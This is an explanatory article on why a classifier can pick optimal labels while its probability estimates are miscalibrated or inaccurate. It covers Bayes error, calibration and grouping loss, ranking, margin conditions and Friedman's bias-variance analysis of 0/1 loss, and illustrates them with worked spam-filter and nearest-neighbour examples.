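# Why a classifier can choose the right label while its probabilities are badly calibrated

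## Labels, probabilities and what it means for each to be wrong

A classifier is a rule that assigns cases to a fixed set of classes. A spam filter assigns messages to spam or ordinary mail, and a diagnostic program might assign scans to "tumour" or "no tumour". The rule uses the features of a case, which are the recorded information about it, such as the words in a message. Developers usually fit the rule to training data, a collection of past cases whose classes they already know.

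Many classifiers compute a number for each class and choose the class with the largest number. Often the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities, such as 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for ordinary mail. Such a classifier outputs both a label and a set of probabilities, and it can do well on one and badly on the other. Labels and probabilities go wrong in different ways, and a probability can be wrong in two separate senses.

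### True probabilities and the best possible label

Two cases can have the same recorded features but belong to different classes, since the features rarely determine the class completely. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, therefore describe a case by a list of true class probabilities, each the fraction of cases with those features that belong to the class. With two classes, η(x) is the true probability of the positive class for a case with features x, and the other class has probability 1 − η(x). The classifier reports an estimated probability of the positive class, η̂(x), which may differ from η(x).

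Most of what follows uses an invented example. Suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of links in a message, and the whole population is 1,000 messages.

| Links in the message | Messages | Spam among them | η(x), true probability of spam | Label with fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | 0.1 | ordinary |
| One | 400 | 160 | 0.4 | ordinary |
| Several | 200 | 180 | 0.9 | spam |

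The true probabilities depend on which features the filter uses. A filter that also used the words in each message would split the one-link messages into smaller groups with different values of η(x).

Zero-one loss is the usual score for labels. It is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over many cases is the error rate. For a message with one link, the label "ordinary" is wrong 40% of the time and the label "spam" 60% of the time. The expected loss on a case is 1 minus the true probability of the chosen class, so the best choice is the top class, the one with the highest true probability. The Bayes rule, which is different from Bayes' theorem, always picks this class. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) builds the same rule by counting, using the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. For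 each number of rings, the rule picks the more common sex. On the book's simplified data, that is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine.

Even the Bayes rule makes mistakes, and its error rate is the Bayes error. For two classes it has a simple formula, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, take as their starting point:

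Bayes error = average over cases of min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

In the example, the Bayes error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22, so no filter that uses only the number of links can have an error rate below 22%. A filter that called every message ordinary would make 380 mistakes in 1,000 messages, an error rate of 38%. Its excess error is its error rate minus the Bayes error, or 16 percentage points.

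Squared error measures how far the estimated probability is from the true one, and for a single case it is (η(x) − η̂(x))². Domingos and Pazzani give an example in which this error is large but the label is still the best one available. The true probability of the positive class is 0.51 and the classifier reports 0.99, so the squared error is about 0.23, out of a maximum of 1. The classifier still chooses the best label, with an expected zero-one loss of 0.49, because the positive class is more likely under either probability. We can compute this squared error directly only for artificial data, because η(x) is otherwise unknown.

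### Calibration

What people can check is whether a classifier's probabilities match frequencies. Calibration is agreement of this kind: of all the cases that receive a probability of 0.8, about 80% should belong to the class. In symbols, for every value s that the classifier reports,

P(Y = 1 | η̂(X) = s) = s

where Y is 1 for the positive class and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, quote the UK Met Office's explanation of its own forecasts: an 80% chance of rain does not turn out wrong because one day stays dry, but over a long run of such days it should rain on about 80% of them. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. As Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, a single case either belongs to the class or does not, so no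 probability other than 0 or 1 can match it. Ten cases at 0.7, of which seven belong, match perfectly.

The calibration curve plots how often the class occurs against the reported probability. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, it is the diagonal. Since few cases receive exactly the same probability, analysts usually group the probabilities into bins and plot one point for each bin, which gives a reliability diagram. Silva Filho and colleagues draw one from 123 rain forecasts that C. Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that point lies above the diagonal. Rain followed 6 (33%) of the 18 forecasts between 30% and 39%, so that point lies close to the diagonal.

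With more than two classes, "calibration" can refer to several conditions. Confidence calibration, which is common and fairly weak, applies only to the probability of the predicted class. Multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the class frequencies.

Two patterns of miscalibration are common. An overconfident classifier reports probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and an underconfident one reports probabilities too close to the middle. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls a classifier overconfident when the probability it reports for its predicted labels is higher than the proportion of those labels that are right. It also notes that one model can be overconfident at some reported probabilities and underconfident at others. A classifier whose labels are right 75% of the time when it reports 0.6, and 85% of the time when it reports 0.95,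 is underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.95.

Overconfidence is different from overestimating the probability of the positive class. Suppose the spam filter gives messages without links a 0.3 probability of being spam, and 10% of them are spam. The filter overestimates the probability of spam, but it is underconfident in its labels, because it labels these messages ordinary with a probability of 0.7 and 90% of them are ordinary.

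### Wrong for the case, or wrong for the group

A classifier's probabilities can be wrong because the estimate for an individual case is far from that case's true probability, or because a set of estimates doesn't match observed frequencies. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) distinguish these as failures of instance-wise and probability-wise calibration, respectively.

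Suppose a spam filter reports 0.25 for messages with at most one link and 0.9 for the rest. Of the 800 messages that receive 0.25, 200 are spam, which is 25%. The filter is perfectly calibrated. It also labels every message as the Bayes rule would, so its error rate is the lowest possible. But 0.25 is wrong for all 800 messages, since the true probability is 0.1 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half. These errors don't affect calibration because they cancel when averaged over the group.

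*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) constructs a classifier that reports only 0.2 or 0.7, is calibrated and has optimal accuracy, yet gives the wrong probability at every point. In the paper's medical example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone is ill and another in which only 20% are. A doctor who treated 0.6 as each patient's own risk would be wrong about all of them. The loss that calibration leaves out is called grouping loss.

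If every estimate equals the true probability of its case, the cases that receive 0.8 all have a true probability of 0.8, and about 80% of them belong to the class. So if a classifier fails a calibration check, some of its individual estimates must be wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence that they are right, because estimates can be calibrated as a group without each being correct.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected passages from well-regarded publications that blur the distinction between calibrated and true probabilities. One is from a 2013 textbook by Kuhn and Johnson, which says that well-calibrated probabilities "must effectively reflect the true likelihood of the event of interest". Even Shaker and Hüllermeier first introduce calibration as alignment with the "ground-truth probabilities", though they later make the distinction carefully. The confusion is understandable because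 decision-makers would like to have true probabilities, but only frequencies can be estimated from the data, since a particular combination of features usually appears once, with one label.

### Accuracy without calibration, and calibration without accuracy

A classifier can have high accuracy, the proportion of correct labels, but poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose there are 100 photographs, 60 of cats and 40 of dogs, all clear enough to identify the animal with certainty. Every true probability is then 0 or 1, and the Bayes error is zero. One classifier always gives 0.8 to the correct animal, so its labels are all correct but its confidence is too low. Another ignores the picture and always gives 0.6 to "cat", the base rate (the overall proportion of cats), so it is calibrated but mislabels every dog.

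| | Always 0.8 for the correct animal | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of "cat" for a cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reported probability of "cat" for a dog | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Correct labels | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Calibration | underconfident: labels at 0.8 are right 100% of the time | perfect |
| Average squared error against the true probability | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The base-rate classifier is calibrated but useless for telling a cat from a dog. Shaker and Hüllermeier make the same point with a football forecaster who gives the home side a 60% chance whoever is playing. Ushio and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which the reported probability is always 0.5 for two perfectly separable classes of equal size. Putting that 0.5 into the formula for the Bayes error gives 0.5, but the true value is 0.

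The last row of the table shows that, judged case by case, the miscalibrated classifier's probabilities are much better than the base-rate classifier's. It is also easy to fix, since replacing each 0.8 with 1 and each 0.2 with 0 makes it perfect. No adjustment of that kind can help the base-rate classifier, because it gives cats and dogs the same number.

### Three things called ranking

People often explain how a classifier can produce good labels from poor probabilities by saying that it only has to get the ranking right. "Ranking" can mean which class scores highest for one case, the order of all the classes for one case, or the order of different cases by score. Only the first meaning applies to the argument about labels.

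With two classes, a classifier that gets the top class right also gets the order right, but with three it may not. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the classifier reports 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the top class is right but the other two are in the wrong order. This does not affect zero-one loss, but it would mislead a user who wanted the two most likely diagnoses.

How well a classifier orders cases is a separate question from how accurate its labels are. The usual measure of order is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. In the spam example, a filter that reports the true probabilities has an AUC of 0.82, counting ties as half. If the filter swaps two of those probabilities,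 reporting 0.4 for messages without links and 0.1 for messages with one link, the labels and the 22% error rate stay the same, but the AUC drops to 0.62. If it instead halves every true probability, reporting 0.05, 0.2 and 0.45, the order stays the same and the AUC is still 0.82. But no message now reaches 1/2, so the filter labels them all "ordinary" and the error rate rises to 38%.

Ranking cases well brings a classifier closer to good probabilities than labelling them well does. Menon and colleagues prove that a calibrated classifier with the best possible AUC must output the true probability for every case. Such a classifier gives two cases the same score only if they have the same true probability, η(x). The frequency of positives among cases with a given score is therefore the true probability of each of those cases, and calibration makes the score equal to that frequency. The result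 doesn't apply to the filter that gave 0.25 to both no-link and one-link messages, because those two kinds of message have different true probabilities.

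## Why only the top class has to be right

### From class probabilities to a label

Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, write a loss as a table of penalties, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. (The calibration in their title is a property of training losses, not of reported probabilities.) For zero-one loss, the penalty is 0 where the label matches the class and 1 everywhere else. A label's expected loss is the sum of the penalties in its column, each weighted by the true probability of that row's class. If three classes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second label has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

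A label incurs a penalty of 1 if the true class is different and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 1 minus the true probability of the chosen class. The estimated probabilities affect this loss only by determining the label, because the classifier chooses the class with the largest estimate. If that class also has the highest true probability, the expected loss is as low as any classifier can make it, however large or small the estimate is.

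The table compares the estimate of 0.99 in the example from Domingos and Pazzani with other possible estimates for the same case.

| Estimate for the positive class (truth: 0.51) | Squared error | Label | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2304 | positive | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 0 | positive | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0.0004 | negative | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | negative | 0.51 |

When the true probability is 0.51, an estimate of 0.49 has a squared error nearly 600 times smaller than an estimate of 0.99, but it produces the worse label. Zero-one loss depends only on which side of 1/2 the estimate falls, while squared error depends on the estimate's distance from the true probability.

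Domingos and Pazzani state the condition for two classes as a theorem. If r is the score for the positive class and s is the score for the negative class, the label is optimal exactly when η(x) ≥ 1/2 and r ≥ s, or η(x) ≤ 1/2 and r ≤ s. The theorem holds even if the scores don't add up to 1 or were computed from a small training sample.

With two classes, a correct label limits the error. The estimate and the true probability are on the same side of 1/2, so they differ by at most 0.5, and the squared error is at most 0.25. The estimate of 0.99 is therefore close to the worst that a correct label allows. The limit is looser with more classes. Suppose there are ten, and the top class has a true probability of 0.11 while the others have about 0.099 each. A classifier that reports 0.99 for the top class is off by 0.88, but its label is still the best one available.

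### What a wrong label costs

When the classifier chooses a class other than the top one, its expected loss increases by the true probability of the top class minus the true probability of the chosen class. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, choosing the second class adds 0.2 to the expected loss and choosing the third adds 0.3. Dinh, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Learning From Non-iid Data*, prove that a classifier's excess error is the average of this difference over all cases.

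With two classes, there is only one wrong choice. The true probabilities are η(x) and 1 − η(x), and the larger minus the smaller is |2η(x) − 1|. This gives the identity from which Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, start:

excess error = average over cases of |2η(x) − 1| if the label differs from the Bayes rule's, and 0 if it does not

The spam example shows how the effect of wrong labels varies by group. Each row shows the result if the filter gives the wrong label to every message in one group and labels the other groups as the Bayes rule would.

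| Group mislabelled | η(x) | Cost per message, \|2η(x) − 1\| | Share of messages | Excess error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 54% |
| One link | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Several links | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 38% |

The groups with no links and one link are the same size, but mislabelling the first adds four times as many errors. When η(x) is close to 1/2, the two labels are wrong almost equally often, so choosing the worse one adds few errors. At 0.51 it adds two errors in every 100 such cases, an excess error of 0.02, and at exactly 1/2 it adds none. The classifier still makes many errors near 1/2, because even the Bayes rule is wrong 49% of the time at 0.51. The excess error counts only the errors the classifier adds to those.

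An estimate is most likely to fall on the wrong side of 1/2 when the true probability is close to 1/2, since a small error is enough. Choosing the wrong label in these cases adds the least to the expected error rate, because the two classes are almost equally likely.

### How large an error is safe

Suppose that class a is the true top class and the classifier chooses class b instead. Write p for the true probabilities and p̂ for the estimates. The cost of the mistake, p_a − p_b, splits into three parts:

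p_a − p_b = (p_a − p̂_a) + (p̂_a − p̂_b) + (p̂_b − p_b)

The middle part is zero or negative, because the classifier chose b for having the largest estimate. Dropping it leaves

p_a − p_b ≤ |p_a − p̂_a| + |p_b − p̂_b|

So the classifier can choose b over a only if its errors on those two classes add up to at least the gap between their true probabilities. The label is therefore right if every estimate is off by less than half the gap between the two highest true probabilities. With two classes, half the gap is |η(x) − 1/2|, the distance from the true probability to the threshold.

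If the true probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap between the top two is 0.2, so the first class still ranks first when every estimate is off by less than 0.1. For example, estimates of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 are off by at most 0.09 and keep the order, while estimates of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20 are off by up to 0.11 and put the second class on top. In general, errors just over half the gap can reverse the order, so no larger limit on the errors would guarantee the right top class.

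The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the 0.51 example, the safe error is only 0.01. An estimate of 0.99 is off by 0.48, but the label doesn't change because the error is away from the threshold. The limit is 0.01 because a larger error toward the threshold would change the label.

Vigogna, Meanti and colleagues (2022), in *Multiclass learning with margin*, prove a version of the guarantee for classifiers that output a vector of scores. Two such classifiers can give a case different labels only if their outputs differ by at least a fixed share of the margin, the gap between the best and second-best score (the share is one half for two classes). They also point out that classification doesn't have a single target function, as regression does when it predicts a number. Any function that gives the same labels as the ideal one will do, even if its scores are far from the ideal ones.

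### A bound on the excess error

Averaging the inequality over all cases turns it into a bound on the excess error. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Decisions*, gives it for any number of classes: the excess error is at most the sum, over the classes, of the average absolute error of the estimates. With two classes whose estimates add up to 1, both estimates are off by the same amount, so the bound becomes

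excess error ≤ 2 × average over cases of |η̂(x) − η(x)|

The bound applies to plug-in classifiers, which estimate the class probabilities and then choose the class with the largest estimate. If the estimates are off by 0.01 on average, the error rate is at most two percentage points above the Bayes error. Györfi adds that the square root of the average squared error can replace the average absolute error in the bound. So if training brings the squared error towards zero, the error rate approaches the Bayes error.

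The bound can be almost exact. If every case has a true probability of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.49, the bound is 2 × 0.11 = 0.22 and the excess error is 0.20. But if every case has a true probability of 0.51 and an estimate of 0.99, the bound is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 and the excess error is zero. The bound is useless there, because even a classifier that always chose the less likely class would have an excess error of only 0.02.

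Other cases fall in between, as two filters from the spam example show. The filter that reports 0.25 for all messages with at most one link has an average absolute error of 0.12, so the bound on its excess error is 0.24, but its actual excess error is zero. The filter that halves every true probability has an average absolute error of 0.19, so its bound is 0.38, and its actual excess error is 0.16.

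The bound is loose because it counts every error in the estimates, while only errors that move an estimate across the threshold affect the labels. It guarantees good labels when the probabilities are accurate, but it doesn't limit how inaccurate the probabilities can be when the labels are good. A two-class classifier can have the lowest possible error rate while the average absolute error of its estimates is anywhere from zero to almost 0.5.

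### When few cases lie near the threshold

Since the estimates only have to be accurate near 1/2, the number of cases there matters a great deal. Audibert and Tsybakov measure it with the margin condition, also known as the low-noise condition:

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C × t^α for every t > 0

C and α are constants that describe the population. The left-hand side is the share of cases whose true probability is within t of 1/2, excluding those at exactly 1/2, where both labels are equally good. With α = 0 the condition excludes no population. The larger α is, the faster the share must shrink as t shrinks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share within t of 1/2 is 2t, so the condition holds with C = 2 and α = 1.

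The effect on the excess error follows in three steps. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the truth.

1. The classifier can mislabel only cases whose true probability is within ε of 1/2.
2. By the margin condition, these make up at most C × ε^α of all cases.
3. Each mistake costs at most 2ε, so the excess error is at most 2C × ε^(1+α).

For evenly spread probabilities and ε = 0.05, the new bound limits the excess error to 0.01, while the plug-in bound limits it to 0.10. For ε = 0.01, the limits are 0.0004 and 0.02. When the largest error in the estimates shrinks by a factor of five, the new bound shrinks by a factor of 25.

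Audibert and Tsybakov use the margin condition to show how quickly labels improve with more training data. Let n be the number of training cases, d the number of features and β the smoothness of η, roughly how many times one can differentiate it. Without the margin condition, the bound on the excess error falls in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is always slower than 1/√n. With it, the bound falls in proportion to n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), provided the cases are spread over their region without gaps or very sparse areas.

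With two features, β = 2 and α = 1, the first rate is n^(−1/3) and the second is n^(−2/3). A thousand times as much data reduces the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The margin condition doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate, so their typical error still falls at the rate n^(−1/3). The labels' accuracy therefore approaches the best possible much faster than the estimates approach the true probabilities.

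The slow general rates of plug-in classifiers had, in Audibert and Tsybakov's words, "raised some pessimism about the plug-in rules". Theorists had already proved fast rates for the main alternative, which skips the probabilities and searches directly for the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Audibert and Tsybakov showed that plug-in classifiers can achieve rates just as fast, and sometimes faster than 1/n.

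But rates faster than 1/n need unusual populations. Dinh and colleagues require (α − 1)β > d, which means η must be smooth and very few cases can lie near the threshold. A smooth η that crosses 1/2 must be close to 1/2 around the crossing. Audibert and Tsybakov show that, under their assumptions, such rates are impossible if η crosses 1/2 inside the region where cases occur. In their example, η touches 1/2 at one point and is below it everywhere else.

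In the most favourable case, no true probabilities lie within some fixed distance of 1/2, except any at exactly 1/2. The spam example is like this, since its closest true probability is 0.4. The excess error can then fall exponentially with the amount of data. Audibert and Tsybakov prove this for an estimator that gives weight to training cases within a neighbourhood whose size stays fixed as data grows. Such an estimator can keep blurring together cases with different true probabilities, so its estimates may never converge to the truth. The labels still converge, because the remaining error is too small to move an estimate across the gap between the true probability and 1/2.

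Vigogna and colleagues obtain exponential rates for several classes and for a range of training losses, including a multiclass form of the logistic loss. With several classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest true probabilities. Dinh and colleagues assume that this gap is rarely small, and their rates do not depend on the number of classes.

The margin condition is hard to check in practice because it concerns the true probabilities, which are unknown. A user cannot confirm it by counting how many estimates lie near 1/2, since an overconfident classifier produces few such estimates even when many of the true probabilities are near 1/2.

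### Changes that leave every label the same

If the size of the estimates does not matter, we should be able to change them drastically without affecting the error rate. With two classes whose estimates add up to 1, a change keeps every label the same if and only if each estimate stays on the same side of 1/2. The table shows four changes to a spam filter that starts with the true probabilities. The odds are the probability of spam divided by the probability of ordinary mail.

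| Change | No links (0.1) | One link (0.4) | Several links (0.9) | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Square the odds | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 | none |
| Move nine-tenths of the way to 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 | none |
| Triple the odds | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.96 | one-link messages become spam |

Squaring the odds doesn't change any labels, because a probability of 1/2 means odds of 1, and squaring keeps odds on the same side of 1. If the odds are tripled instead, any message with an original probability above 1/4 is labeled spam, and the error rate rises from 22% to 30%.

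Preserving the order of the cases is neither necessary nor enough, as the filters with swapped and halved estimates showed.

With several classes there is no fixed threshold. A class can win with 0.34 if the other two have 0.33 each. The choice depends only on which class scores highest for a given case, and applying the same strictly increasing function to all the scores for that case doesn't change their order. For example, they can all be multiplied by the same positive number, which can differ from case to case. Naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies together the evidence from separate features, relies on this when it leaves out a factor that is the same for every class. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 also preserves their order. It turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which makes the classifier look more confident without changing its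 choice.

This is why halving damages the spam filter. The filter halves only the probability of spam, from 0.9 to 0.45, so the probability of ordinary mail rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and ordinary mail wins. If it halved both scores, to 0.45 and 0.05, spam would still win.

Adjusting the score of one class can also improve the labels. Domingos and Pazzani studied concepts that are true when at least m out of n yes-or-no features are true, and found that naive Bayes mislabels some cases even when the data contain no noise. They then added to one class's score the constant that gave the most correct labels on the training data. With this correction, naive Bayes labelled every case correctly for all such concepts with fewer than 18 features, after training on every possible case. On a data set about mushrooms, the same correction raised average accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%. So some of the classifier's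 mistakes came from a shift between the two scores that adding a constant could correct.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation depends on every mistake having the same penalty. Ramaswamy and Agarwal describe a loss for systems that predict a user's star rating for a product, where the penalty is the distance between the predicted and actual ratings. Suppose the true probabilities of one, two and three stars are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. The expected penalties for predicting them are 0.95, 0.75 and 1.05, so the best prediction is two stars, even though it is the least likely rating. A classifier that estimates the probabilities as 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has the right top class, but minimizing the expected penalty under its estimates gives one star. A similar problem can arise with two classes, because unequal penalties move the decision threshold away from 1/2.

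The classifier also has to choose its top class every time, so it can't decline to answer. Ramaswamy and Agarwal give an example with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 1/2 for abstaining, as might suit a diagnostic system that can refer a patient to a doctor. Abstaining is then better whenever the top class has a true probability below 1/2. If three diagnoses have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best label has an expected loss of 0.6, so the system should abstain. If its estimate for the first diagnosis is 0.9, it will answer instead. The classifier also can't draw a label at random according to its estimates. If there are two classes and the top one has a true and estimated probability of 0.9, a system that does this is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for one that always picks the top class.

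Getting the top class right is enough only when nothing but the label matters. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, names two common situations in which more than the label matters. Users may need to rank cases by how likely they are to be positive, or they may need the probabilities themselves. He was replying to David Hand, who had argued that newer classification methods offered little real progress because older ones often had similar error rates. Friedman answered that error rates are a poor way to compare methods, since a method can estimate probabilities much better and gain little in accuracy. He expected flexible methods to do distinctly better where rankings or probabilities matter.

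But poor probability estimates can still raise the error rate. In more than half of Hand's examples, linear discriminant analysis, an older method, had an error rate at least 45% higher than the best method's. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the best method was chosen separately for each problem.

Finally, the true probabilities have to stay the same between training and use. Suppose η(x) falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for some group of cases while the classifier continues to report 0.99. The label it chooses was the best one before the change, but is now wrong 70% of the time, when the other label would be wrong 30% of the time. Friedman regards such changes as a problem for all prediction methods, and one that academic researchers tend to overlook. Changes that fade as data accumulate do less harm. Dinh and colleagues consider training data whose class probabilities move towards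 those the classifier will meet in use. If the gap shrinks quickly enough, their classifier learns at the same rate as it would from data whose probabilities never changed.

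## How errors in the estimates become wrong labels

A classifier's estimates depend on its training data. If a developer retrained the spam filter on a fresh sample of messages, the estimates would change a little, and some might cross 1/2. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, worked out how often this variation produces a wrong label when there are two classes. He found that the average estimate and its spread affect labels very differently from how they affect the accuracy of the probabilities.

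### Bias, variance and the wrong side of 1/2

Suppose we train the same learner on many training sets of the same size and record its estimate for one case each time. The bias is the gap between the true probability and the mean of these estimates. The variance is their average squared distance from their own mean. For squared error, the two simply add:

average of (η − η̂)² = (η − mean of η̂)² + variance of η̂

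For labels, the expected excess error on the case is the cost of a wrong label, |2η − 1|, times the chance of one:

excess error = |2η − 1| × P(η̂ is on the wrong side of 1/2)

To relate this probability to the mean and the variance, Friedman assumed that the estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). When η is above 1/2, this gives

P(wrong side) = Q((mean of η̂ − 1/2) / standard deviation of η̂)

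The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. When η is below 1/2, the numerator changes sign. The probability of a wrong label depends on how many standard deviations separate the mean estimate from the threshold. At one standard deviation, the label is wrong for 16% of training sets, and at two, it is wrong for 2.3%.

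The table applies the formula to a message with several links, whose true probability of being spam is 0.9. Labeling it "not spam" instead of "spam" raises the probability of error by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Learner | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Squared error | P(wrong side) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, mean above 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Erratic, mean above 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
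| Steady, mean below 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2525 | 0.977 | 0.782 |
| Erratic, mean below 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.631 | 0.504 |

The learner with a mean of 0.9 has the correct average estimate and a slightly lower squared error than the learner with a mean of 0.6, but it has four times the excess classification error. Its estimates vary so much that they often fall below 1/2, which produces the wrong label. The other learner's estimates are always far too low, but they stay close enough to 0.6 that they rarely fall below 1/2.

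Friedman's boundary bias measures the part of the bias that matters for labels. Its size is the distance from the mean estimate to 1/2. It is negative if the mean is on the same side of 1/2 as the true probability and positive if it is on the other side. When the true probability is above 1/2, a mean estimate of 0.6 gives a boundary bias of −0.1, a mean of 0.9 gives −0.4, and a mean of 0.4 gives +0.1.

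With negative boundary bias, reducing the variance reduces wrong labels and can bring the excess error as close to zero as we like. If the mean estimate stayed at 0.6 and the standard deviation fell to 0.02, the mean would be five standard deviations from the threshold and the label would almost never be wrong, although the squared error would still be 0.09. With positive boundary bias, reducing the variance produces more wrong labels. In the bottom two rows of the table, the erratic learner does better because its estimates sometimes land on the right side of the threshold by luck.

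### How much depends on the bell curve

A normal distribution extends below 0 and above 1, but a probability cannot. When the erratic learner's estimates have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, they can stay between 0 and 1 only if the learner reports 1 for 90% of training sets and 0 for the other 10%. The probability of a wrong label is then exactly 0.10, compared with 0.091 under the normal approximation, and the excess error is 0.08 instead of 0.073. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training case behaves this way when similar cases share the same true probability.

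The approximation is worse when the distribution is lopsided. Suppose the estimate is 0.55 for 70% of training sets and 0.05 for the other 30%. Its mean is 0.40, so the boundary bias is positive, yet the label is right 70% of the time. Friedman recommends using the median in such cases. Here the median is 0.55, which is on the correct side of the boundary.

The exact result does not assume a normal distribution. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, writes the excess error of any two-class learner in terms of the label it chooses most often for a case. If π is the share of training sets that lead to the other label, the excess error on the case is |2η − 1| × π when the most frequent label is the best one, and |2η − 1| × (1 − π) when it is not.

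### Over-smoothing and nearest neighbours

Friedman used this analysis to explain why some simple methods with poor probabilities produce good labels. Many of them over-smooth, which means that they move every estimate towards ȳ, the proportion of positive cases in the training data:

η̂ ≈ (1 − α) × η + α × ȳ

The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures the amount of smoothing. If the two classes are equally common, ȳ is 1/2, and smoothing moves an estimate towards 1/2 without crossing it. Smoothing also reduces variance, because each estimate averages over more data. So heavy smoothing can make the probabilities much less accurate while improving the labels. Friedman gave the same explanation for the success of naive Bayes.

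The K-nearest-neighbour method estimates the probability for a case as the share of positives among the K most similar training cases, so a larger K means more smoothing. The monograph *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes why labels are easier for this method to predict than probabilities. Near a given case, the true probability might fluctuate wildly but always stay above 1/2. The neighbours' labels then give a poor estimate of its value, but most of them are still likely to be positive.

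Friedman tested the method on artificial data with 20 inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class depends only on whether the first input is above 1/2, so every true probability is 0 or 1 and the Bayes error is zero. He averaged the results over 20 training sets of each size and found the best K separately for squared error and for classification error.

| Training cases | Lowest squared error | Best K for squared error | Lowest error rate | Best K for labels |
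|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.165 | 10 | 16.5% | 57 |
| 800 | 0.120 | 14 | 6.0% | 417 |
| 3,200 | 0.099 | 17 | 2.9% | 1,651 |
| 12,800 | 0.083 | 17 | 1.3% | 7,953 |

With 128 times as much data, the squared error only halves, while the error rate falls by a factor of nearly 13. At the largest training size, the K that gives the lowest error rate is 7,953, which is 62% of the training data. Only 6,400 of the training cases are positive, so a neighbourhood that large cannot give an estimate above about 0.80, even for a case whose true probability is 1. These estimates are poor, but they are stable and on the right side of 1/2.

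The squared error falls slowly because, with many inputs, even the nearest training cases are far away (the curse of dimensionality). In 20 dimensions, a cube that holds 1% of the space must have sides 79% as long as those of the space itself. The neighbours of a case therefore come from nearly the full range of the first input, including the wrong side of the boundary. With 12,800 training cases, going from 2 inputs to 20 multiplied the squared error by about 36 and the error rate by about 6, so irrelevant inputs made the labels worse too, but much less than the estimates.

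Friedman also found that, with 3,200 training cases, any K between about 500 and 2,000 gave about equally accurate labels, but the best K for estimating probabilities was 17.

### When one class is more common

Over-smoothing moves estimates towards the base rate, which can change the labels. It would be safe if it moved them towards 1/2. In the spam example, 38% of messages are spam. Suppose the filter moves each estimate nine-tenths of the way from the true probability to 0.38. The estimates become 0.352 for messages without links, 0.382 for one link and 0.432 for several. All are below 1/2, so the filter labels every message ordinary and the error rate rises from 22% to 38%. Boundary bias is now positive for the messages with several links.

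Friedman repeated his simulation with one class three times as common as the other, in both the training data and the cases to label, so the common class had a base rate of 3/4. Cases of the rarer class have a true probability of 0 for the common class, but smoothing moves their estimates towards 3/4, and many cross 1/2. Cases are three times as dense on the common class's side of the boundary, so that class makes up half of the neighbours once a quarter of the neighbourhood's volume lies on that side.

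| Training cases | Lowest squared error | Lowest error rate | Lowest error rate after subtracting 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| 800 | 0.109 | 15.4% | 6.0% |
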